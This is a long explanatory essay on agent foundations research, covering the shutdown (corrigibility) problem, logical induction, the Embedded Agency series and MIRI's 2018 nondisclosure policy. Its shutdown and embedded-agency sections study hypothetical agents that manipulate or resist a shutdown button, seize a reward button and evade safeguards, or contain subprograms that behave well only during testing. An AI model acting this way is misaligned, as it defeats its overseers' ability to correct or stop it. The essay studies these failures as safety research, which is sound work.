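Suppose the run is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] would be 10, and f would raise the value of a shutdown to 10 as well. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5, which breaks the condition about causing a press. If an existing arm presses the button after heads,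 the agent gains by removing it, which breaks the condition about preventing a press.

The theorem and the example are consistent because the theorem covers only a formal stand-in for manipulation, which the researchers needed in order to prove anything about it. They used actions that lower the agent's expected score under U_N and change the chance of a press. They warned that fitting this description was neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An agent that takes extra trouble to make its helpers obedient may reassure its programmers and so make a press less likely, which fits the description but is innocent. Building the arm is manipulation, but it does not fit because it raises the agent's expected score under U_N.

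They thought the coin problem might be fixable. The agent treats an unpressed button as evidence that the coin landed well, and acts as if keeping the button unpressed could change the toss. Philosophers have long criticised one theory of decision-making for the same mistake, and a better account of what would happen under each action might avoid it. The problem with helpers looked harder to fix because it comes from the compensation itself. It also exposed a gap in the conditions, which do not specify how much of its normal work an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. There should be some limit, since otherwise the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

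Even U_S is hard to write. An agent halfway through a construction project might endanger people nearby if it suddenly stopped controlling its machines. If it has to dismantle what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days.

### Later answers and changes to the question

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reviews several later proposals before adding its own. In the off-switch game of Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an AI accepts shutdown because it is trying to maximise a person's utility and is unsure what that is. But this works only if the AI already has the right aim, and giving it that aim is a hard open problem. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong looked for a corrigible way of behaving instead of a corrigible utility function. Their method needs a description of the world that leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signal. The paper's own proposal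 is a procedure for converting any goal into one that accepts updates, and it is meant to work even for an agent that knows of its own existence.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), other researchers proved that no single reward function can meet all five 2015 conditions across a whole class of situations. In these situations, an agent maximises a single stream of reward, with later rewards counting for less. Its options include shutting down for a reward of zero and tampering with the reward so that it stays permanently high. Designs that score safety separately from performance can avoid this limitation.

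The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved three theorems about the problem. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on AI governance, describes them as showing that agents that satisfy modest-looking conditions on rational choice will often try to keep the button from being pressed, or sometimes to get it pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so. Patience and the ability to tell better options from worse ones make an agent useful, but they can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

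*The Law of Stop* concludes that nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, so regulators should rely on permissions and outside controls. Such controls may well be sensible, but the conclusion is stronger than the theorems support. The theorems apply only to agents that meet their assumptions, and a designer can consider dropping any of those assumptions.

Some people would change the conditions. The 2015 paper treats an agent that seeks its own shutdown as potentially very dangerous. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) argues for building such agents and replies to the 2015 objection that they would manipulate people into shutting them down. Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2026 that being switched off should be an AI's primary goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule against causing a shutdown request, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe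 may be right to encourage people to shut it down.

The table compares four statements of the problem. The *Utility indifference* entry on Arbital, an online explanatory reference, describes a switch that changes an AI from one goal to another.

| Statement | May the agent prevent the signal? | May it cause the signal? | What else must it do, besides obey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | No | No | Build only obedient helpers and otherwise do its normal work |
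| Arbital | No | No | Want to keep the switch working, even if it can modify itself |
| Thornley | No | No | Otherwise pursue its goals competently |
| *Revisiting the shutdown problem* | No, in specified circumstances | Yes | Respond to any kind of shutdown request, not only a button |

These differences matter to a newcomer who wants to know whether the problem is solved. A shutdown-seeking AI could satisfy the 2026 statement but fail the 2015 one, and Thornley's list leaves out helpers, the case where the compensating term did worst. The newcomer can check a proposal against any row, but she also has to decide which row describes what people need. That depends on things the toy model leaves out, such as how easily an AI could frighten people into pressing the button.

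### Why probability theory assumes that you know everything that follows

Researchers had been collecting conditions for logical uncertainty for much longer. The difficulty comes from a basic rule of probability that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. For example, if the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it in the logician's sense. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then also be certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning requires them to give that claim probability zero. Probability theory therefore rules out 10%, which is the sensible answer for someone who has not calculated the digit. The statistician I. J. Good noticed the problem by 1950.

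The same thing happens with ordinary computer programs. MIRI used the example of choosing between two sorting methods, quicksort and mergesort, for a particular set of data. Running both would show which is faster but defeat the purpose of choosing. A programmer knows that quicksort is usually faster, but probability theory does not tell her how to use this relevant fact.

One proposal is to apply the rule only after someone has proved that A implies B. This removes the absurdity but doesn't determine what the probabilities should be before the proof, when she needs them.

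### Conditions that cannot all hold

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) wrote that a major obstacle was that nobody knew what would count as a satisfactory solution. Instead, researchers usually listed properties a good reasoner should have and checked which were compatible. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen such properties from decades of work in philosophy, logic and computer science. For example, a computer should be able to carry out the method, the reasoner should not be certain of anything without proof, and about 30% of the statements to which it assigns a 30% probability should turn out true.

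Some of the conditions are too easy to meet. Logicians call a set of probabilities coherent if every theorem gets probability 1 and the probabilities of two incompatible statements add up properly. No computer can produce a fully coherent set, so researchers asked for a method whose probabilities become coherent in the limit of unlimited time. Abram Demski had published one in 2012. But a method can reach the right limit without being useful before then. Suppose a program gives every statement probability zero, searches through all possible proofs, and raises a statement to 1 when it finds a proof. It will eventually give probability 1 to exactly the provable statements, but it will never give a useful estimate for any statement it has not yet proved.

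Other conditions cannot be met together. One reasonable-sounding condition, which the logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964, is that a reasoner's confidence in a true general claim should approach certainty as it checks more and more cases. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes is true, a reasoner that has checked enough even numbers should come to believe it.

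Will Sawin and Demski proved at a MIRI workshop in July 2013 that any computable method that satisfies this condition, along with some plausible coherence conditions, must give arbitrarily low probabilities in the limit to some short true statements. These statements have the slightly more complicated form "for every x there is a y such that ...". The twin prime conjecture has this form, because it says that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2, but the theorem is not about that conjecture in particular.

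The proof gives useful feedback to anyone designing such a method, because it rules out a whole family of designs. It also turns a matter of taste into a choice with a known tradeoff. A researcher can, for instance, keep Gaifman's condition and give up computability, or give up Gaifman's condition, as Garrabrant and colleagues did.

MIRI did not release the report on the result until December 2014, seventeen months after the workshop. In the meantime, an outsider working on logical priors could have spent a long time looking for something that a few people already knew was impossible.

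### Two partial results in 2016

In April 2016 MIRI announced solutions to two parts of the problem. One part is to notice logical relationships before proving them. If two claims about a slow program cannot both be true, their probabilities should add up to at most 1 before anyone has run the program. The other part is to use observed frequencies to assign probabilities. A reasoner that has seen many digits of pi, and has no quick way of calculating a distant one, should give each possible value a probability of about 10%.

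Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, dealt with logical relationships. They considered a procedure that produces new probabilities in each round, and lists of statements that a computer can generate quickly. The procedure is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each statement in a quickly generated list provably implies the next, the probability of the nth statement in round n settles down to a limit.
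- Take three quickly generated lists for which, for every n, there is a proof that exactly one of the three nth statements is true, even if no proof shows which one. The sum of their probabilities in round n tends to 1.

A student can use this definition almost at once to prove one of the paper's theorems in a few steps. Suppose a program quickly generates a list of theorems whose proofs get longer very fast. She uses the theorems as one of the definition's three lists and fills the other two with the same contradiction, repeated forever. In each triple, exactly one statement is provably true and the other two are provably false, so the three probabilities must tend to a sum of 1. The contradiction's probability tends to 0, so the probability of the nth theorem must tend to 1, even when the proofs are far too long for the procedure to have found them.

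The definition does not cover the digits of pi. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves pointed out that it does not require a procedure to assign a probability of 10% to each possible value of a digit it cannot calculate.

Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor worked on frequencies in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. Their predictor uses the results of small computations to predict the results of large ones, and it may have to wait arbitrarily long to find out whether a prediction was right. These delays defeat a standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters that have done well so far. Suppose a single coin toss decides a long run of results. If it lands heads, a forecaster that always says "1" is right throughout the run, and the standard method gives it a lot of weight, though it was right about only one toss. The new algorithm avoids this by scoring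 forecasters on sparse, independent subsets of their predictions. Under strong assumptions, it eventually matches the best possible predictions, but with very weak guarantees about how long that takes.

The methods for one part did not help with the other. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Soares agreed that neither algorithm was particularly interesting by itself, but he was surprised that the simple ways of getting each property were, on the surface, incompatible. Instead of asking "how should one reason about mathematics?", researchers could now ask the much more exact question of how to get both properties in one algorithm.

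Outsiders could also check the work. An expert reviewer found gaps in a central proof of the paper on delays and suspected that considerable effort would fix them, and Taylor published clarifications. MIRI's announcement also linked to forum posts that recorded how Garrabrant developed the results, so a newcomer could see some of the reasoning that the finished papers leave out.

### A market in mathematical statements

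Attempts to combine the two results led to logical induction later that year. Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each day, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement in some formal language. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Anyone may buy or sell at the reasoner's prices. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes a growing list of proofs.

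A trader is a strategy for buying and selling. Its holdings have no single value while questions are still open, so Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every "world" that is still plausible on that day. A world labels every statement true or false. It is plausible if it agrees with everything proved so far and does not break the simple rules for "and", "or" and "not". If Tᵢ stands for the trades on day i, the values to consider are

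{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n is a day and W is a world still plausible on day n }.

The trader exploits the reasoner if these values have a lower limit but no upper limit, so that the trader's possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are not. A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. "Efficiently computable" means that the time needed to compute the trader's strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

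For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $4.50 before then, which is the most it could ever have lost. From day 10 every share is worth $1, so the trader gains another 50 cents each day without limit, and the reasoner therefore fails the criterion.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader who doesn't know what A and B mean can still buy ten shares in A at 20 cents and ten in B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the proof of "A or B" appears, at least one of A and B is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

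Garrabrant and colleagues also require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, which prevents a paradox. The statement "My price today is below 50 cents" is true if its price is below 50 cents, so traders should buy it, and false otherwise, so they should sell. If a trader switched suddenly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the market would have no stable price. Under the rule, a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

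This also suggests how to build a reasoner that meets the criterion. For any single trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one "supertrader" and sets prices at which the supertrader would not trade. The paper proves that this works for any slow process that publishes proofs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives a shorter version of the definition and theorem. Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) explained the idea to mathematicians within weeks of the original paper.

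### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to meet only two of the seventeen conditions: a computer can run it, and nobody can exploit it in practice. They then proved that ten others follow. In many of the proofs, they assume that the reasoner lacks some good property, then describe a trader that would get rich from the flaw.

For instance, to show that each probability eventually settles down, suppose the price of some statement keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents. A trader can buy one share whenever the price is low and sell it whenever the price is high, making at least 20 cents each time. Its profits grow without limit, while its risk stays small because it never holds more than one share. That contradicts the criterion, so the price must converge. The full proof must also make the trader's orders continuous.

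A reasoner that meets the criterion has both properties that had been hard to combine. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The reasoner learns the pattern, and by day n it is confident that the program will output 0, 1 or 2 on input n, however long the program takes to finish. The reasoner also settles on a probability of about 10% for each possible value of a distant digit of pi, if no efficient method predicts those digits.

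This is good evidence that the criterion captures something real about reasoning, because people who were not thinking about traders had proposed most of the ten conditions separately over many years. The criterion resembles a familiar argument for ordinary probability theory, that a person whose beliefs break its rules will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. That argument puts no limit on how much the bookmaker can work out, whereas logical induction protects the reasoner only against bookmakers with limited computing time. The reasoner therefore does not have to know everything that follows from what it knows.

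### What the criterion leaves open

Sawin and Demski's result shows that the reasoner cannot meet Gaifman's condition. It also fails the condition that the method be efficient enough to use. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal", and no computer can calculate in general how long the reasoner will take to learn a pattern. There is also no way to direct it at one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

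The most important gap for agent foundations concerns the 2014 agenda's logical counterfactuals, which are questions about what would follow if a program gave an output that it does not give. Before anyone has proved which output the program gives, the reasoner has to treat the other outputs as possible, and its beliefs about them may be reasonable. But in the limit it assigns probability zero to every false statement about the output, and the theorems do not guarantee sensible answers about what would follow if such a statement were true.

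The criterion is precise, but it concerns only the long run, so changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a reasoner satisfies it. A reasoner could give absurd answers for a million days and still qualify. A student who builds a program inspired by the idea therefore can't check whether it meets the criterion by running it for a while. She needs a mathematical proof about how it behaves forever.

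Once researchers had exact definitions, they could answer smaller questions too. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* considers a reasoner that updates its beliefs whenever someone shows it a proof. Learning that A implies B tends to lower its confidence in A and raise its confidence in B. Someone who chooses which proofs to show can therefore lower its confidence in a statement by proving that the statement implies many others, or raise it by proving that many others imply the statement. The post argues that a broad class of reasoners can be manipulated this way, so their beliefs may never settle.

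The result left open whether a reasoner could escape by taking other information into account. *An Untrollable Mathematician* reports that Sam Eisenstat answered the question by constructing a reasoner that does. He started from a known method that draws statements at random and rejects any that contradict earlier ones by simple logic, then reinterpreted the resulting sequence. Nobody can manipulate the reasoner's beliefs in this way, and they converge to a coherent set. The question had a clear yes-or-no answer, which someone other than the person who posed it could find and a third person could check.

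### Checking the answer and choosing the question

In an email that Soares published in 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 shutdown paper, wrote that such work benefits the world mainly by "posing understandable problems crisply enough so that people can see they are open". After that, he said, the benefit comes from the simpler properties of whatever solution someone finds, since complicated details will not carry over to real AI systems. He described progress on off switches as a series of steps. People first joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding the switch, and then realise that utility indifference is an open problem. Next they solve it for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and much later they find a version that works with real machine learning.

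The history of the shutdown problem supports part of this. The 2015 paper did not solve the problem, and its mathematics is mostly short algebra. Yet a decade later, philosophers and computer scientists who had no part in writing it were still proving theorems about its conditions. They could do this because the paper stated what a solution had to achieve and showed how one attempt had failed. Their work is good evidence that the problem had become legible, but it cannot establish whether the world is safer as a result.

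Logical induction fits the claim less well. Philosophers had asked for a weaker version of the betting argument as early as 1967. The decisive choice was to limit the traders' computing time, let them see the prices and require their orders to vary continuously with the prices. That takes a page to state, but showing that a computable reasoner could meet the criterion took substantial mathematics, and the proofs fill a long appendix. Until that was proved, the criterion could have turned out to be impossible to meet, like the combination that Sawin and Demski had ruled out.

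In both cases, once the conditions were on paper, a trained outsider could look for counterexamples, find gaps in proofs, or show that some of the conditions conflict. Choosing the conditions took most of the insight, and that skill is much harder to learn from the published work. Soares said that deciding which loose ends to pursue was largely a matter of mathematical intuition, and that he and his colleagues found it very hard to explain their intuitions, even in long conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff.

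Yudkowsky's standard also makes failure hard to interpret. He said that Armstrong's original proposal "completely failed to work" but was still a lot of conceptual progress, because people who had seen it fail knew what they had to fix. A newcomer can usually find out that her proposal has failed, but to tell whether anyone has learned anything from it, she needs to know which mistakes other people have already made and which ones they would find surprising. She would probably have to ask someone in the field.

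## Embedded Agency, the 2018 introduction for outsiders

From the autumn of 2018, newcomers could start with *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) instead of the 2014 agenda and its technical papers. *Embedded Agency* explains many of the same difficulties from the beginning, using two cartoon characters and a series of small puzzles. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as an informal survey of obstacles. It has no exercises and only brief lists of open problems, but readers can learn from it what the researchers are confused about and why the obvious answers fail.

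### Alexei and Emmy

"Embedded Agency" uses the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change his brain.

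"Embedded Agency" uses Emmy as an example of an embedded agent, like the program that manages an office building's electricity. Her decision is part of the world she is trying to change, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what makes it better than the actions she never takes. She is too small to store a complete description of that world, and she might damage her goals while improving herself. Her parts may also work against each other.

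Hutter's AIXI, which extends Solomonoff's predictor to choosing actions, is a mathematical model of an agent like Alexei. It considers only environments that a computer program could produce, and no computer can run AIXI, so AIXI is not part of any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant say AIXI makes them feel they really understand how Alexei works, and they want to understand Emmy equally well.

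This is the closest "Embedded Agency" comes to a success condition for the whole subject. The student can see what a finished theory looks like for Alexei, but she would have to rely on her own judgement, or someone else's, to decide whether a new formula explained Emmy in the same way.

### Four areas of confusion

Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four overlapping areas. The first, decision theory, is about how to choose when the world is not a function of your action. In one of their examples, a card game, Alice draws a card that is High or Low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. The rules give Bob a reason to state p honestly.

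If Alice draws a Low card and shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if Bob knows that she always shows Low cards, he will know that a hidden card is High, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a High card. Always showing Low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing her card costs 25 cents every time. So before the game, she would want to commit to hiding even a Low card.

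Updateless decision theory, which the programmer Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends doing whatever your earlier self would have committed to. It works well in the card game, but it assumes that the earlier self could foresee every situation, which Emmy cannot do.

**Embedded world-models** are models that fit inside an agent much smaller than its world. A standard reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts its confidence towards those that predict well. Many guarantees for this method assume that one of the hypotheses is true. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if none is true, the reasoner's beliefs may swing back and forth forever.

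For example, suppose a reasoner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time, but the coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds on the 60% hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. When heads are ten ahead, the reasoner favours 60% by about 58 to 1. But with a fair coin, tails will almost certainly be ten ahead at some later point, and the reasoner will then be just as confident in 40%, so more tosses never settle which hypothesis the reasoner favours.

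**Robust delegation** is about passing a goal to something more capable, such as a successor or a future self. Suppose programmers press a reward button whenever an AI does something they like. A capable AI that wants the reward has a reason to seize the button and to get around each new safeguard. Demski and Garrabrant describe a design, which Daniel Dewey published in 2011, that removes this incentive. The agent scores the predicted results of each plan with its current estimate of what people value, and seizing the button scores badly.

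The agent still has to learn what people value, and it might make that easier by giving them a drug that makes them want only the drug. A newcomer can see from this that progress in the field often means setting up the problem differently, which removes an old failure and reveals a new one.

Other parts of this area include results that a newcomer can check with simple algebra. Suppose a designer scores actions with an imperfect measure, which is wrong by at most c on average when actions are picked at random from a trusted set. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action may pick the one with the largest error. A "quantilizer" instead picks at random from the top-scoring fraction f of the set. Even if all the error falls on those actions, it averages at most c/f among them. With c = 0.1 and f = 1%, the limit is 10. The designer can trade performance against risk by changing f,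 but still needs a way to find the trusted set. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to keep using the rule when it rewrites itself.

**Subsystem alignment** is about conflict within an agent. An agent that searches through many programs for one that does a job may find one that has its own goals and behaves well only during testing. Demski and Garrabrant reduce this worry to a program that should print 1 forever and must never print 0. A tester who can watch the output but cannot understand the code must keep watching until every program of the same length that will ever print a 0 would have done so. That wait grows with program length faster than any function a computer can calculate. The result is about arbitrary programs, so it does not show that testing works this badly on programs produced by a particular training method.

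### How an agent can prove that it should take $5

The best-known puzzle in *Embedded Agency* is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The agent and its world are both short programs, and each can refer to the other's code. The world pays whatever amount the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of this form:

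"If the agent takes 5, the world pays x, and if the agent takes 10, the world pays y."

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe because it seems impossible to prove that taking the $5 gives more money.

The trouble comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can also prove P. In symbols, where □X means "X is provable", the theorem is

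□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb showed that a reliable system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. This is surprising because it seems that a reliable system should be able to prove this about any statement.

Now let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5, the world pays 5, and if the agent takes 10, the world pays 0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof.
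2. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. The world pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.
6. The first five steps use only logic and the two programs' code, so the agent's formal system can prove the statement in step 5.
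7. By Löb's theorem, the system can also prove P. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

P is true, since the agent takes the $5, receives $5, and never takes the $10. The agent's mistake is to use P to decide what to do. "If the agent takes 10, the world pays 0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, so it gives no information about what would happen if the agent did. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since a longer search only makes the agent more likely to find the proof. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would get.

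### Three repairs that fail

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making $10 the default and $5 the choice that follows a proof. A fairer agent would search for a proof about what both bills pay, starting with the shortest, and take the better bill. This agent takes the $10, because it is very easy to prove that each bill pays its own value. But if the world is a more complicated program that always pays the same amounts, that proof has to work through the complications. The spurious proof can skip them and stay short, so the agent finds it first.

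Uncertainty does not rule out this failure, though people often suggest that a real agent could never be certain of its own action. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the same way when it reasons about that case. Uncertainty can also produce bad predictions. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous, because it would then be insane. If it goes left for that reason, it has learned nothing about the right-hand path.

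The third repair is to make the agent occasionally try each action at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns from experience what taking the $10 bill earns. But an action taken unpredictably can have different results from the same action taken habitually. For example, someone applying to be a security guard might face an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, so stealing once could be profitable, but an applicant who stole as a matter of policy would not get the job.

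### What the student can do next

A student who knows some logic can check the argument, then change the agent and see what happens. For example, step 4 depends on the standard rule that a false statement implies everything, so she could try a logic without that rule. Löb's theorem also helps prove a more encouraging result about programs that cooperate by finding proofs about each other.

A newcomer can use the failed repairs to test any new proposal. An agent built on the proposal should take the $10, even when the world's code is complicated. It should not avoid an action merely because only a broken agent would take it, and it should distinguish a random theft from a policy of stealing.

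Passing these tests is not enough, because a program whose only instruction is "take 10" solves the five-and-ten problem but explains nothing. Demski and Garrabrant say people find such problems easy because they look at them from outside. Anyone who can replace one agent with another has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, "which is most of the work", but Emmy has to find that division from inside.

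Demski and Garrabrant also wonder whether correct answers to "what would happen if" exist at all, and concede that they may be fooling themselves. But people do make decisions somehow. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might say that she would have to be blind to take the $5, and this strange prediction does her no harm. Demski and Garrabrant do not expect future AI systems to pass up the $10 because of Löb's theorem, so the student cannot test her answer by checking whether a chatbot takes it.

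### Formats and revisions

MIRI's *Embedded Agency* lets newcomers choose how much detail they want. Its index page links to a short hand-drawn version, a longer text and a lightly rewritten paper from early 2019. The page also lists about fifty further readings by topic, from technical reports to Thomas Nagel's philosophy book *The View from Nowhere*. The readings appear in the order the text refers to them, so newcomers cannot tell which to read first or which they can skip.

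Demski and Garrabrant substantially revised all the versions in August 2020. In *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"*, Demski explains that the old version sometimes "gestured at an idea but didn't go far enough to really explain". The revision introduces the five-and-ten problem more slowly and gives random exploration a full section instead of a few sentences. It also adds a discussion of programs that print 1 for a long time and corrects a formula. A moderator wrote that the additions filled in many of the most confusing parts. Early readers therefore had a less complete explanation, at least of the puzzles that Demski later rewrote.

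### From a list of problems to one mystery

Demski and Garrabrant call *Embedded Agency* "largely a refactoring" of Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda. Refactoring is a programmers' term for reorganising code without changing what it does. The 2014 agenda listed things that would be useful to know for aligning AI. *Embedded Agency* instead presents one mystery, how an agent inside the world works, and several smaller ones that follow from it. The table compares some of the questions.

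| Subject | 2014 agenda | *Embedded Agency* |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a world that contains the predictor | What is the task, and how should we score it? | How can an agent learn a model that includes itself, and what structure should the model have? |
| Choosing an action | What must "would happen if" mean for a procedure to find the best action every time? | How does any agent manage to choose when it can know its own choice? |
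| Uncertainty about mathematics | Which starting probabilities are satisfactory? | How do logic and probability fit together? |
| Accepting correction | Which utility function lets preferences switch without a reason to cause or prevent it? | How can an agent get a smarter successor to allow changes? |
| Conflict between an agent's parts | No separate problem | How can an agent search for solutions without creating something that works against it? |

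The new arrangement makes it much clearer why the problems belong together. A newcomer to the 2014 list might not have seen what logical uncertainty had to do with trusting a successor. Both problems arise because Emmy is too small to work out everything that follows from what she knows, including what a smarter version of herself will do. Demski and Garrabrant also give much more space to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once someone optimises for it, and divide it into four kinds.

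But some questions became less exact. In 2014 the problem of predicting the world came with a model answer, Solomonoff's, and three blanks to fill in; by 2018 even the form of the answer was in doubt. Demski and Garrabrant leave out the five conditions for the shutdown button, although they cite the paper that contains them. Low-impact agents and moral uncertainty no longer have their own entries.

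They also deliberately loosened the connection to alignment. Researchers had usually justified work on these problems by the risks of advanced AI, but the afterword, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), presents the problems as an intellectual puzzle. It still gives AI risk as the ultimate reason for the work, but usually doesn't link a particular problem to a particular failure. The worry is that future developers will build powerful systems while still using the wrong basic concepts. The afterword argues that curiosity helps researchers recheck their assumptions, whereas people looking for practical results are more tempted to build on shaky premises to reach a conclusion.

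That is a reasonable way to do basic research, but it gives the student less guidance in choosing a problem. She can see that Emmy is confusing, but she can't tell whether understanding the card game would help with alignment more than understanding the coin.

### What readers made of it

Commenters on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, were enthusiastic about *Embedded Agents*, the opening instalment. One called it the "friendliest explanation" of MIRI's agenda as of 2018. Another wrote that the series "was the first time I felt I understood MIRI's research". A third said that its terms and concepts had become part of their "basic intellectual toolkit".

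The post also ranked first of 75 in the *2018 Review*, a vote on the year's best writing on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's parent site. Only 59 of the 430 eligible users voted, and the median post received 17 votes, but the organisers thought it very unlikely that the posts at the very top could have ranked much differently. The voters were regular users of a site where MIRI's ideas were already familiar, so the result does not show how well the post works for a mathematician who has never heard of MIRI.

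These comments are good evidence that *Embedded Agency* helped people understand the problems, but weaker evidence that it helped anyone work on them, since a reader can start using a concept without proving a theorem about it. Subsystem alignment was the area that grew most visibly. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which examines in detail what happens when a search finds a program that is itself searching for something. Demski and Garrabrant adopted its terminology in their revision. But MIRI's reading list had already cited the paper as a draft, so the series can't be credited with starting it.

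One reader asked what share of the alignment problem embedded agency made up and what the other major pieces were. Garrabrant declined to estimate the share because he did not want to seem to be justifying his own research. As for the other pieces, he replied, "That is what I am trying to figure out."

He said that most alignment researchers start with a plan, look for what is wrong with it and try to fix it, whereas his group was trying to build up understanding until the problem looked easier. He illustrated the difference with a story of Hubinger's, adding that the comparison did not quite capture his own approach. The story was about a puzzle in which simple robots have to cross a maze. Hubinger proposed solutions and looked for counterexamples, while Garrabrant proved whatever he could about the robots until he found that he had proved a solution.

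Hubinger's way of working gives a beginner more feedback, since each counterexample shows that a particular idea has failed. With Garrabrant's, she can check every proof and still not know whether she is any closer to solving the whole problem. His answer is honest about the state of the field, but it also means that researchers have no map of the whole problem to give newcomers.

### MIRI stops publishing most of its results

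Two weeks after the afterword appeared, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) publicised both the series and the new policy. Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. He was writing mainly about MIRI's newer, engineering-heavy programme, but MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes the policy as applying to its "research overall".

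One of Soares's reasons was that MIRI was in a hurry, and he thought researchers would make faster progress if they did not have to explain and justify half-formed ideas. He compared such ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed the notes into a few equations, and most scientists could wait for those instead of reading the notes.

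He also worried that a better understanding of alignment might help people build more powerful AI. Some ideas would be safe to share, like interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation but does not make computers faster. Others might be more like probability theory, which cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph but helped people invent programs that can. It is hard to tell in advance which kind of idea you have. Soares reported that this worry made researchers avoid whole lines of thought, and that they thought more freely in meetings where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. This is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' own impressions.

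He acknowledged substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, and would get less feedback from people elsewhere. It had also been encouraging its staff to treat exposition as "a secondary priority", even in work meant for the public.

The Faraday comparison can also be used to argue for openness. Soares says Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work. Maxwell could not have done so if Faraday had kept that work private. Under MIRI's policy, an outsider who might do for MIRI's work what Maxwell did for Faraday's would first have to contact MIRI or join it. Soares invited such people to do so, but they would have little new work to read before deciding.

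He acknowledged that the earlier work had been hard to follow. He often met people who had read some of MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood the reasons for the research. He wrote that his own academic papers did a bad job of explaining what had confused him and how the result made him less confused, and he apologised for that. He also said that the new programme seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than agent foundations did, so MIRI could hire people whose research taste was a less exact match. This implies that people in agent foundations had needed that taste because the work gave them so little guidance.

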